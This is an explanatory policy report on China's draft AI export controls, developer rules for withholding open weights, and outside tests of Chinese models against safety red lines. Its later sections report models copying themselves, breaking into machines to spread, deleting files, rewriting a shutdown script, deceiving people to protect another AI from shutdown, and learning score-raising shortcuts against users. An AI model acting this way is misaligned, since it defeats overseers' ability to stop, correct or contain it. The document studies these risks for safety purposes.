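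On 23 October, MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered for the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models, according to Token Runner. The evidence that DeepSeek has registered is weaker. Yuyuan Tantian said on 22 October that both companies had completed registration and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", but DeepSeek did not immediately answer Reuters' request for comment.

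Registration is not a licence, as Token Runner points out, although the word "obtained" suggests that the ministry approved something. The notice supports Token Runner's point, since it gives no criteria for approval, no waiting period and no grounds for refusal. In practice the difference may be small, because few Chinese companies would publish a registered model if the ministry asked them to wait.

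The duty has not stopped companies from releasing strong models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, more than two weeks after the duty began.

Comments closed on 15 November, and the ministries appear not to have published a final list by early December. Registration is therefore the only binding part of Announcement No. 48 so far, and the thresholds could still change.

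### One model, several routes abroad

If the ministries adopted the draft unchanged, a Chinese company's new model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of K3, would be restricted because of its size, even if the company hadn't shown it to anyone. The restriction would apply whatever the model's rank and however much computation went into it.

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft | Who holds the weights afterwards |
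|---|---|---|
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence on filing | Anyone |
| Sells access from servers in China | Outside the controls | The company |
| Runs it on its own cloud servers abroad | An export, but an automatic licence can apply | The company |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | An export that needs an ordinary licence | The company and one customer |
| Trains it on core data and then tries to export it | Prohibited | The company |

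The open release requires one filing. Once the weights are online, the technology is in the public domain and permanently outside the export controls. If a tester discovers a month later that the model can copy itself to other machines, the ministry can take no further action on that version under the export rules.

Hosted access requires no filing as long as the servers are in China. To give European users faster service, the company would have to move a copy of the weights to Europe. That copy counts as an export, but an automatic licence could apply because the spokesperson described the risk of using a company's own overseas cloud as relatively controllable.

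If a bank in Singapore wanted to run the model on its own machines, under a contract that forbids sharing it, the company would have to apply for an ordinary licence, which officials could refuse. This is the strictest treatment of any route for a restricted model, even though the bank is a known customer with good reasons to guard its copy. Publishing the weights would need only the automatic licence, though it would make the model available to the bank and everyone else in the world.

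The draft rules are strictest where the fewest people would receive the weights, so a company that failed to get a licence for the bank could publish the weights instead. The ministry might close this gap by attaching conditions to automatic licences, or by interpreting the word "essentially" in its promise as allowing it to refuse some.

The order of the tiers makes more sense as trade policy. A private transfer gives one foreign company an advantage and brings China little in return. An open release brings Chinese developers users and reputation, and Beijing has repeatedly promised to support open releases. If the main concern were that open models can't be recalled, open releases would face the strictest rules.

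If the company had trained the same model on core data, the model would be in the prohibited class. An automatic licence wouldn't help, because only restricted technology can be licensed. It is less clear whether the company could offer foreigners hosted access. The spokesperson exempted companies that use restricted models to serve foreigners, but didn't mention prohibited ones. The weights would stay in China, though, which suggests that hosted access would be allowed under the ministry's own test of whether technology crosses the border. A cautious company would offer such a model only to domestic customers.

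The model could behave the same way after this change, with the same size, hacking skills and readiness to obey a shutdown command. The prohibition protects the data, which a clever user might extract from the model or infer from its answers.

### How much of this is about human control

The spokesperson said that one purpose of the AI items is to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Stan's translation). The ministry was using the state's usual wording to justify a trade measure. If the claim were accurate, the draft would be the closest thing in Chinese law to the scientists' red lines.

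The spokesperson gave the example of technology for generating malicious code, and described a risk of misuse. The technology could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and might harm both China and humanity if "non-state actors or malicious entities" got hold of it.

The spokesperson also used *shikong*, the Chinese term for loss of control, twice. The first use was in a general answer about AI, biomedicine and solar power, where the spokesperson said the controls were meant to prevent technology from getting out of control and spreading improperly. Nobody fears that a method for making solar cells will escape its operators, so the word almost certainly means there that the state loses control of who has the technology. The second use concerns only AI and appears next to "proliferation" in a sentence about working with other countries. It could mean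 either that the state loses control of who has AI or that AI escapes its operators.

Token Runner, the spokesperson and the press have described about ten of the 23 AI items, and most of these serve other aims.

The bans on core-data models and on agents for defence or government work, along with the restriction on important data, protect state secrets and sensitive systems. Controls on chip design and large clusters protect China's industrial position. Chinese analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) cite national security and "preventing the outflow of core technologies" as reasons. Officials and experts give the same two aims in China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026). Reuters' account, in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), adds competition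 with Washington.

The draft's items on malicious code and vulnerabilities are about misuse, and they are partly stricter and partly looser than what the scientists proposed. The malicious-code item overlaps with the Beijing red line on cyberattacks, which covers systems that carry out seriously harmful attacks *autonomously*, because one of the spokesperson's answers describes the malicious-code technology as "autonomously driven" by AI. But technology for finding vulnerabilities is only restricted, and the spokesperson offered automatic licences for open-sourcing AI technology in general, without excluding this kind. Huang would have forbidden anyone to publish a model that can find vulnerabilities.

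The restriction on advanced agents comes closest to addressing loss of control. An agent that can plan 20 steps, use 200 tools and work alongside 59 others has more ways to act without supervision than a chatbot does, and it would be harder to stop. But these numbers measure how much a system can do, and an obedient system could exceed all of them. None of the items described so far depends on whether a model can replicate, deceive its testers or resist being switched off.

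The size and computing thresholds could be a rough substitute, since larger models tend to have more dangerous capabilities. But the registration thresholds the scientists requested at their Beijing dialogue would apply whether or not a model crossed a border. Under the draft, the company's duty begins only when technology is about to leave China, so even a very dangerous model is not covered if it stays on a server in Beijing.

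It would be unfair to expect an export list to do a safety regulator's job, but the ministry could use the list for safety later. The guiding principles in the 2023 edition of the catalogue allow export bans to protect national security, the public interest, or people's health and safety. Those grounds are probably broad enough to cover a model that has failed a self-replication test. The ministry would then only need to define the test and require the results before issuing an automatic licence.

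Through registration, officials already learn which models companies think are covered and roughly when they will be released, while the weights can still be held back. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), argues that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the flow of open models, but isn't doing so. For now the ministry has asked for no evidence about how a model behaves, so it is still mainly up to developers to judge whether a model is too dangerous to publish. DeepSeek, for example, has written its own tiers.

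## How Chinese developers decide which weights to withhold

Chinese companies promised to be careful with dangerous models well before the Ministry of Commerce took an interest, but for two years their promises included no usable rule for which weights to withhold. DeepSeek published one on 3 December 2026. The rule is voluntary, and DeepSeek's own staff apply it.

### Promises without thresholds

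In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Zhipu was the only Chinese one, though MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. Each company promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if the company couldn't keep the model's risks below them. Publishing weights is a form of deployment, so on paper Zhipu had agreed to withhold the weights of any such model, two months after its chief executive signed the Beijing red lines.

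The companies also had to publish their thresholds before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Zhipu appears to have missed that deadline. Its closest equivalent is the open-weight framework it wrote with Concordia AI, which came out 21 months later and gives recommendations to developers in general.

In December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed a set of domestic commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China, an industry body with links to the government. By then, DeepSeek and Moonshot had released reasoning models that competed with OpenAI's o1, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) says concern about risk grew alongside such advances. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, disclose more about their models and do safety research. They set no thresholds and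 didn't promise to hold back a model that failed a test.

A newer version of the commitments calls for companies to examine more closely how people could abuse AI in frontier fields. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes this as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. Even on that reading, the provision does not cover AI that escapes control.

### The Shanghai framework

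Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI filled in some of what the pledges lacked. They published the first version of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025, as an example for developers to adopt, and version 2.0 in July 2026. (TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which also has a version 2.0, is a separate state document.)

The framework's red lines and early-warning yellow lines divide models into green, yellow and red zones. In the original framework, a developer may deploy a green-zone model routinely while monitoring it. A yellow-zone model needs stronger protections and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, the developer must suspend its development, deployment or both.

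To place a model, evaluators consider three things together. The *deployment environment* is where the model runs and what oversight it has there. The *threat source* is the person or thing that might start the harm. The *enabling capability* is a skill the harm requires. In a misuse case, the threat source is a person, such as a criminal who wants malicious software. In a loss-of-control case, it can be the model itself, if training has left it with aims its developers didn't intend.

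The laboratory's tests divide loss of control into several areas, including self-replication, strategic deception, AI research without human control, and collusion between AI systems. A model that copies itself inside a sealed test has shown an enabling capability. Whether it also crosses the framework's red line depends on its inclination to copy itself outside the test and its ability to get the passwords and rented servers it would need. The scientists' Beijing statement is stricter, since the ability to replicate unaided is enough to cross its red line. A model could therefore cross the scientists' red line while remaining in the framework's yellow zone.

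The laboratory tried out the first version immediately. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) placed every model it covered in the green or yellow zone and found that none crossed a yellow line for cyberattack or uncontrolled AI research. Liu, Yu and colleagues updated that assessment to version 1.5 in February 2026, under the same title.

### The same zones for open weights

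Much of the framework's advice for the yellow zone assumes that the developer still runs the model. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues published a version for open weights that replaces that advice with choices the developer makes before release.

| Zone | General framework | Open-weight version |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Routine deployment with monitoring | Full release, provided that versions modified by outsiders would also pose an acceptable risk |
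| Yellow | Stronger protections and controlled deployment | Staged release, access for vetted researchers, or hosted access while the developer evaluates the weights |
| Red | Suspension of development, deployment or both | Suspension or postponement of the release |

Tse and colleagues add a fourth factor, *societal resilience*, which is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. A developer might withhold a strong hacking model this year and publish it next year if hospitals and power companies have by then repaired the weaknesses it can find. This is sensible, but it requires the developer to judge the defences of every country where someone might download the weights.

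They distinguish four groups that might use those weights: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to the developer's own. A developer can't rely on few people knowing how to remove a model's safeguards, because one professional team can do it and upload the result for everyone else.

The open-weight version keeps version 2.0's red lines on loss of control, so a model that crosses one should stay private. But its risk analysis doesn't cover loss of control, so developers get no advice on how large a safety margin to keep. DeepSeek included loss of control in its policy the following month.

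### DeepSeek's two approvals

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These four areas nearly match those in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so DeepSeek probably wrote it partly with European regulators in mind.

Liu Xiaojie (刘, 2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek uses "loss of control" in the usual sense. ChinaTechNews adds that this risk area includes autonomous self-replication and self-improvement, the subjects of the first Beijing red line.

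DeepSeek approves hosted service and open weights separately, so permission to put a model on its website doesn't extend to the weights. Cheng (程, 2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, describes three questions that evaluators answer in order:

1. What can the model do?
2. Does it tend to do it?
3. Can the protections available in that channel bring the risk down to an acceptable level?

The second question matters because a model that can deceive people but has no tendency to do so poses a different risk from one that does it unprompted. The third is the reason for having two approvals. Because DeepSeek's filters don't come with the downloaded weights, it tests candidates for open release without them, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains. (In Concordia AI's shutdown test, a DeepSeek model misbehaved much more often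 with the filters off.)

DeepSeek then compares the candidate with the strongest open-weight models and the leading closed models. It does this separately for each of the four risk areas, because a model with mediocre overall scores could still be more capable than any other model in one dangerous area.

| Level in a risk area | How the candidate compares | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
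|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis; strict protections, preferably ones that still work after release; tests without filters, and consideration of a staged release; explicit approval from the company's ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Committee approval, and a red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin |

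A red-line analysis asks how far the model is from an unacceptable outcome, and DeepSeek takes its categories of red lines from version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework, according to ChinaTechNews. The safety margin is the distance that remains:

safety margin = red line − remaining risk

The remaining risk is the risk left after applying the protections that still work in that channel. For downloaded weights, these are mainly the choice of training data and the model's training to refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and records the uncertainty and its causes. It also records how much the release adds to existing risk, alone and combined with other releases.

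If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek won't go ahead with that release. It can then pause, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

### One model through the levels

Suppose DeepSeek has trained a model and scores it from 0 to 100 in each area. The scores below are invented to show how the comparison works. In practice, DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits.

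| Risk area | Strongest open model | Leading closed model | Candidate | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 80 | 68 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological | 50 | 70 | 41 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 65 | 72 | 58 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 45 | 55 | 56 | L3 |

Under DeepSeek's policy, a single L3 is enough to block the release of the candidate's weights unless the company can document a margin. This holds even though the candidate would look unremarkable in an overall ranking, with an average of about 56, compared with 55 for the strongest open model and 69 for the leading closed model.

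DeepSeek might still offer the model on its website, with filters on the answers and staff watching for abuse. To assess the weights for release, testers switch off the filters and repeat the tests. They might find that the model can copy itself to a second machine if a user tells it to and supplies a password, but that it never tries this unprompted and fails whenever it has to find the password itself.

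The experts now have to decide whether that failure leaves a sufficient margin. They could argue that the model still needs human help for an essential step. But anyone who downloads it could supply the password or train the model to find one, and the next version might learn to find one without special training. Careful experts could disagree, based on the same test results, about whether the margin is wide or almost gone.

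If the committee is satisfied, DeepSeek records the margin and can publish the weights. If not, the company might retrain the model with fewer of the skills that let it operate other computers. If this lowered its loss-of-control score to 50, the model would be L2 in that area as well as in cyberattacks. It would no longer need the documented margin that L3 requires, but it would still need a red-line analysis and the committee's approval.

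A model's level can also change while the model stays the same. If a rival published the weights of a model that scored 75 for cyberattacks, DeepSeek's score of 68 would fall under L1 instead of L2. If an American company launched a closed model that scored 60 for loss of control, DeepSeek's original score of 56 would fall under L2 instead of L3. The export draft's top-ten test has the same weakness.

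### Counting only the added risk

The comparison with models already public rests on *marginal risk*, the risk that a release adds to what people could do without it:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

A company that withholds a hacking model protects almost nobody if criminals can already download an equally good one, and it deprives security teams of a tool. Tse and colleagues take this idea from a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor and others, and recommend it partly because it spares weaker models from heavy scrutiny.

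OpenAI's researchers applied this reasoning to an open-weight model in 2025. They trained it for biological and cyber misuse, then compared it with existing open and closed models. They found that it might increase the biological capabilities available in open models, but only slightly, and this finding contributed to the decision to release the model.

A closed model is a poor baseline for deciding whether to withhold weights. An attacker using one has to get past its filters and risks losing the account, so publishing the weights of an equally capable model gives attackers a new way to avoid both obstacles. DeepSeek partly accounts for this by applying stricter requirements when a model matches the closed ones.

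Marginal reasoning has a more serious problem when several developers apply it in turn. Suppose the strongest open model scores 60 for cyberattacks and the red line is at 75. Four companies then release one model each, and each model scores four points more than the last. Every company can truthfully say that it added only four points, but the strongest open model now scores 76, which is past the red line. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that small increases can compound in this way, and advise developers to review the trend periodically.

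DeepSeek's policy would stop some of this. Any model that matches or beats the strongest open model is at least L2, so DeepSeek has to compare it with the red line as well as with rival models. If DeepSeek's analysis were accurate, it wouldn't publish the model that scored 76.

Suppose another company releases an open model that scores over the red line. If DeepSeek's next model then scores 75.5, which is over the red line but below the strongest open model, it is classed as L1 and doesn't need a red-line analysis, although the ordinary safety assessment might still catch the problem. Cheng reports that DeepSeek records a release's cumulative contribution to risk, but doesn't describe a limit at which the total would stop a release.

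This may not matter much for hacking. An attacker will usually choose the best tool available, so a slightly weaker second tool adds little. Loss of control is different because each running system is a source of danger. A second public model that can evade its operators creates new chances for something to go wrong, in other companies and on other machines, even if one is already available. Marginal risk is therefore a poor reason for putting a model in L1 for loss of control, even where it's a good one for misuse.

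A model could also be worse than its rivals at copying itself but much more likely to try. If DeepSeek compares only capability, that model might get the lower level. Liu Xiaojie describes the levels as comparisons of capability, whereas Cheng describes L1 as lower risk, which could include how likely a model is to try.

### Who judges the margin

DeepSeek has set up an ethics committee to oversee its AI risk management policy. The committee's members, of whom there are at least seven, including a chair and two vice-chairs, come from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Outside experts may join when necessary, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, but DeepSeek decides when they are needed.

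Some of the committee's members will therefore come from teams that want the model released. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek has tried to limit this conflict of interest by separating the teams that evaluate models from those that manage releases. This should make it harder for a product manager to pressure a tester, but it doesn't settle what happens when the testers advise against a release and the committee disagrees.

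Outsiders will see only part of DeepSeek's reasoning. The company promises a model card with every release of a general-purpose model. The card will state that DeepSeek has evaluated the model under the policy, list the risk areas covered, summarise the results, including any from outside testers, and give the reasons for release. But ChinaTechNews points out that DeepSeek hasn't promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for L3 models, so readers may learn that a margin exists without being able to check its size. The scientists who met in Venice wanted developers of such models to submit a full safety case.

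Shortly before it published the policy, DeepSeek paid an outside evaluator, Concordia AI, to test DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813. Concordia published the results on 25 November. This was a good sign, but no published account of the policy mentions a requirement for such an evaluation before each release. Concordia also helped write the red lines that DeepSeek uses and worked with Z.ai on the open-weight framework, so a mistake in its thinking could affect both the standard and the evaluation.

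The tests may be too weak. Removing the server-side filters leaves the model's refusal training in place, and a downloader can undo that training by retraining the model, sometimes with a handful of examples. Tse and colleagues consider tests of maliciously retrained versions a necessary step before open release. Accounts of DeepSeek's policy describe tests without filters and don't mention retraining. If DeepSeek doesn't test retrained versions, it could greatly underestimate the risk and overestimate the safety margin by the same amount.

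### After a mistake

DeepSeek says it will follow news reports and research about its released models and accept reports through a public contact channel. If someone shows after a model's release that the margin was not real, DeepSeek can correct the model card, improve the next model and change its hosted service, but it cannot change copies that people have already downloaded.

DeepSeek also says its licence and acceptable-use terms will cover the harms in the policy. This is hard to reconcile with its usual MIT licence, which allows any use. DeepSeek would need a different licence or additional terms to forbid uses such as training a model to resist shutdown, and a malicious user would ignore either.

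Tse and colleagues recommend that if a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, the response should shift to the wider ecosystem, including hosting sites and companies that use the model. They consider it unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open model and causes harm. DeepSeek's policy includes no penalty for the company if it breaks its commitments, and Liu Xiaojie doubts that companies will reliably keep such commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

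Withholding a safe model would be a much less visible mistake than releasing a dangerous one. If DeepSeek withholds a model that was safe, outsiders may never learn that it existed or why the company kept it back. They also couldn't tell whether the company acted for safety or commercial reasons, since keeping a strong model closed can bring in more API revenue.

The three levels apply to models that DeepSeek is considering for release. A model that fails can stay on DeepSeek's computers, where the company says it protects weights from theft and unauthorised access, but the Beijing red lines would still apply to it. The levels include no step for pausing or delaying training, though some American developers have recently done so. Liu Xiaojie reports that OpenAI paused internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic moved the start of its next model's main training from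 November to January.

### The other developers

None of the other leading Chinese publishers of open weights appears to have a comparable policy of its own.

| Developer | Public rule for withholding weights | Relevant action |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Levels L1 to L3 | Commissioned an outside evaluation of V4-Pro |
| Z.ai | Recommendations written with Concordia AI; no separate company rule found | Released GLM-5.3 in stages |
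| Moonshot | None found | Says it reduced the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Alibaba | None found | Signed the industry alliance's commitments |
| MiniMax | None found | Signed the Seoul commitments |

Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 is the best practical example. In August 2026, citing the risk of misuse, Z.ai gave vetted security partners access first, in controlled settings. It then widened access and opened an API, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations and preparations. Tse and colleagues present this as a way to keep many of the benefits of openness while the developer can still change its mind. The approach works only if the developer is willing to stop when a partner finds something serious, and Z.ai hasn't published what result would have made it stop.

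Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, a step similar to one of DeepSeek's remedies, which is to remove a dangerous capability before release. But Moonshot hasn't published a threshold that would require it to do the same for its next model. Alibaba kept some of its largest models closed for over a year, but the known reasons were mainly commercial. MiniMax's registration with the Ministry of Commerce concerns exports and requires no safety evidence.

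These companies' choices also affect what DeepSeek can publish. Whenever a rival's open release becomes the strongest in one of the four risk areas, DeepSeek can publish a more capable model in that area at L1, whether or not the rival did any red-line analysis. On 4 December, a day after DeepSeek published its policy, TechNode listed a new open model from Alibaba, Qwen4-35B-A3B, and a new flagship from MiniMax, M4.

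## How close Chinese open models come to the red lines

A developer like DeepSeek needs test results to judge how far a model is from a red line. Outside researchers have been publishing such results for Chinese open models since December 2024. Most of the early work was on self-replication, the subject of the first Beijing red line.

### Copying in a prepared environment

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) examined whether models that anyone could download could copy themselves. Google and OpenAI had recently given their own leading models the lowest risk rating for this ability. The team, at Fudan University in Shanghai, tested two weaker models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Meta's Llama 3.1-70B. They connected each model to an agent program that let it run commands on a computer, told it to replicate itself on that machine, and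 did not intervene.

A trial counted as a success if a second copy of the whole system, model and agent program together, was running at the end and didn't depend on the first. Qwen succeeded in nine of ten trials and Llama in five of ten. Neither ever refused. (In one failed trial, the system shut down its own model server while looking for the cause of an error.)

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, repeated the experiment with 32 open models, 15 of them from Chinese developers, and gave each ten trials. This time the model had to copy itself to a separate virtual machine and install missing software there. Larger models had two hours and smaller ones had 40 minutes. Eleven of the 32 succeeded at least once. Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in seven trials, and Qwen2.5-14B, which can run on a mid-range PC,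 succeeded in three. Success correlated with general ability, and no model that scored below 39 on LiveBench, a broad benchmark, succeeded in any trial.

The team then put Qwen2.5-72B in three harder situations, and it succeeded at least once in each. In one, the model read in a file that its operators planned to shut it down and replace it. It had been told to keep the system running and preserve ongoing work during the upgrade, and it copied itself to another machine, although nobody had mentioned copying. In another, the target machine lacked software or disk space, and the model deleted files there to make room. In the third, the team told the model directly to prevent its own shutdown. They ran this test only once.

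The first paper's title is right if *assistance* under the Beijing red line means only help with the copying itself. Nobody helped the models during a trial, but the researchers had already supplied the target machine, the access details and a folder containing everything the copy needed. If assistance includes that preparation, the models didn't cross the line, because people had done the hardest steps in advance. Pan signed the Shanghai Consensus in July 2025, so at least one signatory believes that published models had crossed a red line before he signed.

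An AI system needs to do much more than copy itself to survive outside a laboratory. RepliBench, a set of tests from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also covers opening a cloud account, passing an identity check, getting weights out of a protected server, and keeping control of the copies afterwards. A system that can't pay for rented computers won't run on them for long. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* cites researchers who argued in September 2025 that an agent's autonomy, persistence, objectives and access to tools matter far more than whether it can start another copy.

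However, the RepliBench step in which a model steals its own weights hardly applies to a published model, because those weights are already on public websites.

### Copying onto machines the model must break into

In May 2026 the research group Palisade tested models with less help than the Fudan team had given (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). Palisade gave each model the name of another machine but no access to it. The model had to find a weakness, break in, copy over the weights and agent program, and get the copy to answer questions. The table shows the results against the first target.

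| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |

The two American models copied Qwen's weights because their own weights stay on their developers' servers. Their results show how well a stronger model can do the task, but not that those models could spread themselves. Claude's success rate on this test rose from 6% for a May 2025 version to 81% for a February 2026 version, and Air and colleagues expect open models to keep improving too.

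Qwen3.6-27B gained full control of the target in 28 runs but left a working copy in only 16. Air and colleagues blame this gap mostly on practical problems such as slow transfers, which better software around the model might fix.

They also tested whether a copy could keep spreading by itself. They started Qwen3.6-27B once, with a single prompt, on a machine in Canada. It broke into a machine in the United States and installed a copy of itself. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland reached a fourth machine in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it there.

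This is the best evidence that a Chinese open model can cross the red line on replication, but the targets were easy. Each had no defences, one simple weakness planted by the researchers, and the graphics processors (GPUs) needed to run the model, which few machines on the internet have. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, calls such test environments "soft jelly" compared with a company network under even moderate monitoring. Air and colleagues largely agree, and think that finding suitable machines is probably the main obstacle to replication outside tests.

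A simple calculation shows why the supply of targets matters so much. A self-copying system spreads only if each copy makes more than one new copy before somebody stops it:

new copies per copy = success rate × suitable targets attacked before it is stopped

At a success rate of 33%, each copy would have to attack more than three suitable machines, on average, to replicate once. In the laboratory that would take a few hours, since one replication took 30 to 60 minutes. On the internet, finding even one such machine might take far longer, and defenses would lower the success rate.

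Researchers disagree about how quickly anyone would notice a model copying itself. Air and colleagues point out that large transfers of model files are routine in the AI industry and that companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, thinks the covert spread of a current large model would be easy to detect because such models need so much storage and computing power. That argument is sound for a model the size of Kimi K3, but much weaker for Qwen3.6-27B, which needs only one GPU and did better at copying itself than its larger relative.

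Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, describes a newer experiment in which an agent found weaknesses about 80% of the time, exploited them in 53% of those cases, and copied itself after 88% of the successful exploits, for an overall success rate of about 37%. The agent had ready-made tools for the copying steps, so the Palisade test was more demanding in that respect.

Hintze tested a different kind of reproduction, in which a language model writes a program that trains a new model, which can then produce offspring. Of seven open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, Qwen3.6-27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B wrote working programs. The offspring were tiny models that could only reproduce, so they fall well short of the "similar or greater abilities" that a new system must have to count under the red line.

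### Copying to stay in service

In the Fudan and Palisade tests, the researchers mostly told the model to copy itself. Shanghai AI Laboratory tested whether a model would do so because the situation called for it. In the February 2026 update of the laboratory's risk evaluations, Liu and colleagues put 21 model variants in charge of an online service and told them to keep it available. An automated process kept shutting down parts of the service to save resources. Starting more copies in the same place helped only briefly, because the process removed those too, so the lasting solution was to set up a separate deployment that the process didn't touch.

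| Model | Started a copy | Set up a separate deployment | Made more than three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B without reasoning | 100% | 10% | 70% |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 40% | 90% |
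| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 20% | 80% |

Liu and colleagues call the separate deployment an "escape" from termination, which is a strong word for what happened. Starting more copies of a service is an ordinary task for a system administrator, the agents had been given that job, and every copy stayed inside the same computing cluster. The last column is more worrying, because an agent that makes copies it doesn't need is poor at staying within limits. Chinese open models were not clearly worse on this measure than American closed ones. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are weak evidence about Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4.

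There is less evidence on self-improvement, the other half of the same red line. Liu and colleagues studied agents that learn from a stored memory of earlier jobs. Many learned shortcuts that raised their scores but worked against the people they were supposed to serve. Even after a safety warning, Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max behaved unsafely in every sales and customer-service case, Moonshot's open Kimi K2 in every sales case and 80% of the service cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in none.

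In another experiment, agents spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could rewrite the files that held their standing instructions. An agent running on MiniMax-M2.1 was especially active, but its changes were harmless or even useful. When the researchers gave its revised file to DeepSeek-V3.2, four of 30 hidden attacks succeeded against that model, compared with seven before. Posts about safety were unusually common on the network, which may explain the improvement.

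An agent that edits its notes changes its own behavior but doesn't train a more capable model. Neither experiment tested whether an AI system could build its own successor.

### The shutdown script

Concordia AI's measurements are broader. In 2025 it launched a platform that compares models from 15 developers in China and abroad on cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* says Concordia built the platform because developers' own assessments lack common standards and independent checks, and one-off outside tests don't show how risks change over time.

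DeepSeek then commissioned Concordia AI to examine V4 Pro more closely. According to Concordia's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results itself. DeepSeek didn't review or veto the findings, and the two had agreed on the fee in advance. Faisal's *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (2026) reports that the testing was black-box, meaning that evaluators worked only with the model's inputs and outputs.

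Concordia rated the model's dangerous capabilities below those of the leading closed and open models in all five areas it tested, according to Techkoll's *Deepseek lät externt bolag testa om flaggskeppet V4 Pro kan undkomma mänsklig* (2026). Crónica Viva's *DeepSeek pagó una evaluación externa* (2026) reports that Concordia found only a "limited capability" to replicate or to deceive people, and substantial safety improvements since the April version.

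The result that drew attention was that the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of the relevant runs without provider-side safeguards and in 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews, which doesn't give the number of runs. The safeguards cut the rate of attempts by about 70%, but a hosted version of the model would still resist shutdown fairly often under the same conditions.

For someone who downloads the weights, 40% is the more relevant number, but the rate could be higher after someone trains the model further, which black-box testing can't show. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, reports that people can bypass the safeguards. However, Concordia found the 40% rate in scripted tests, not in live use, so the model wouldn't necessarily resist 40% of real shutdowns.

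The rate also doesn't show why the model resisted. It may have treated the script as an obstacle to finishing its task, without any wish to survive. Resistance would be a problem for an operator either way, but clearer instructions about priorities might fix it if the model was only trying to finish its task. They would probably do little about a wish to survive.

A month earlier, a second Chinese group, Fangcun AI, had seen something similar in an evaluation covered by Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). AsiaOne reported that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions but could still disable shutdown software, exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks.

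This is not unique to DeepSeek. Researchers at two University of California campuses gave seven models a task that would lead to another AI system being shut down. *AI shutdown controls may not work as expected, new study suggests* (2026) lists three Chinese open models among them, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, alongside American closed models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. All seven acted to protect the other system, according to Fortune (2026), and the researchers saw behaviour that included deceiving people, disabling shutdown and moving weights elsewhere.

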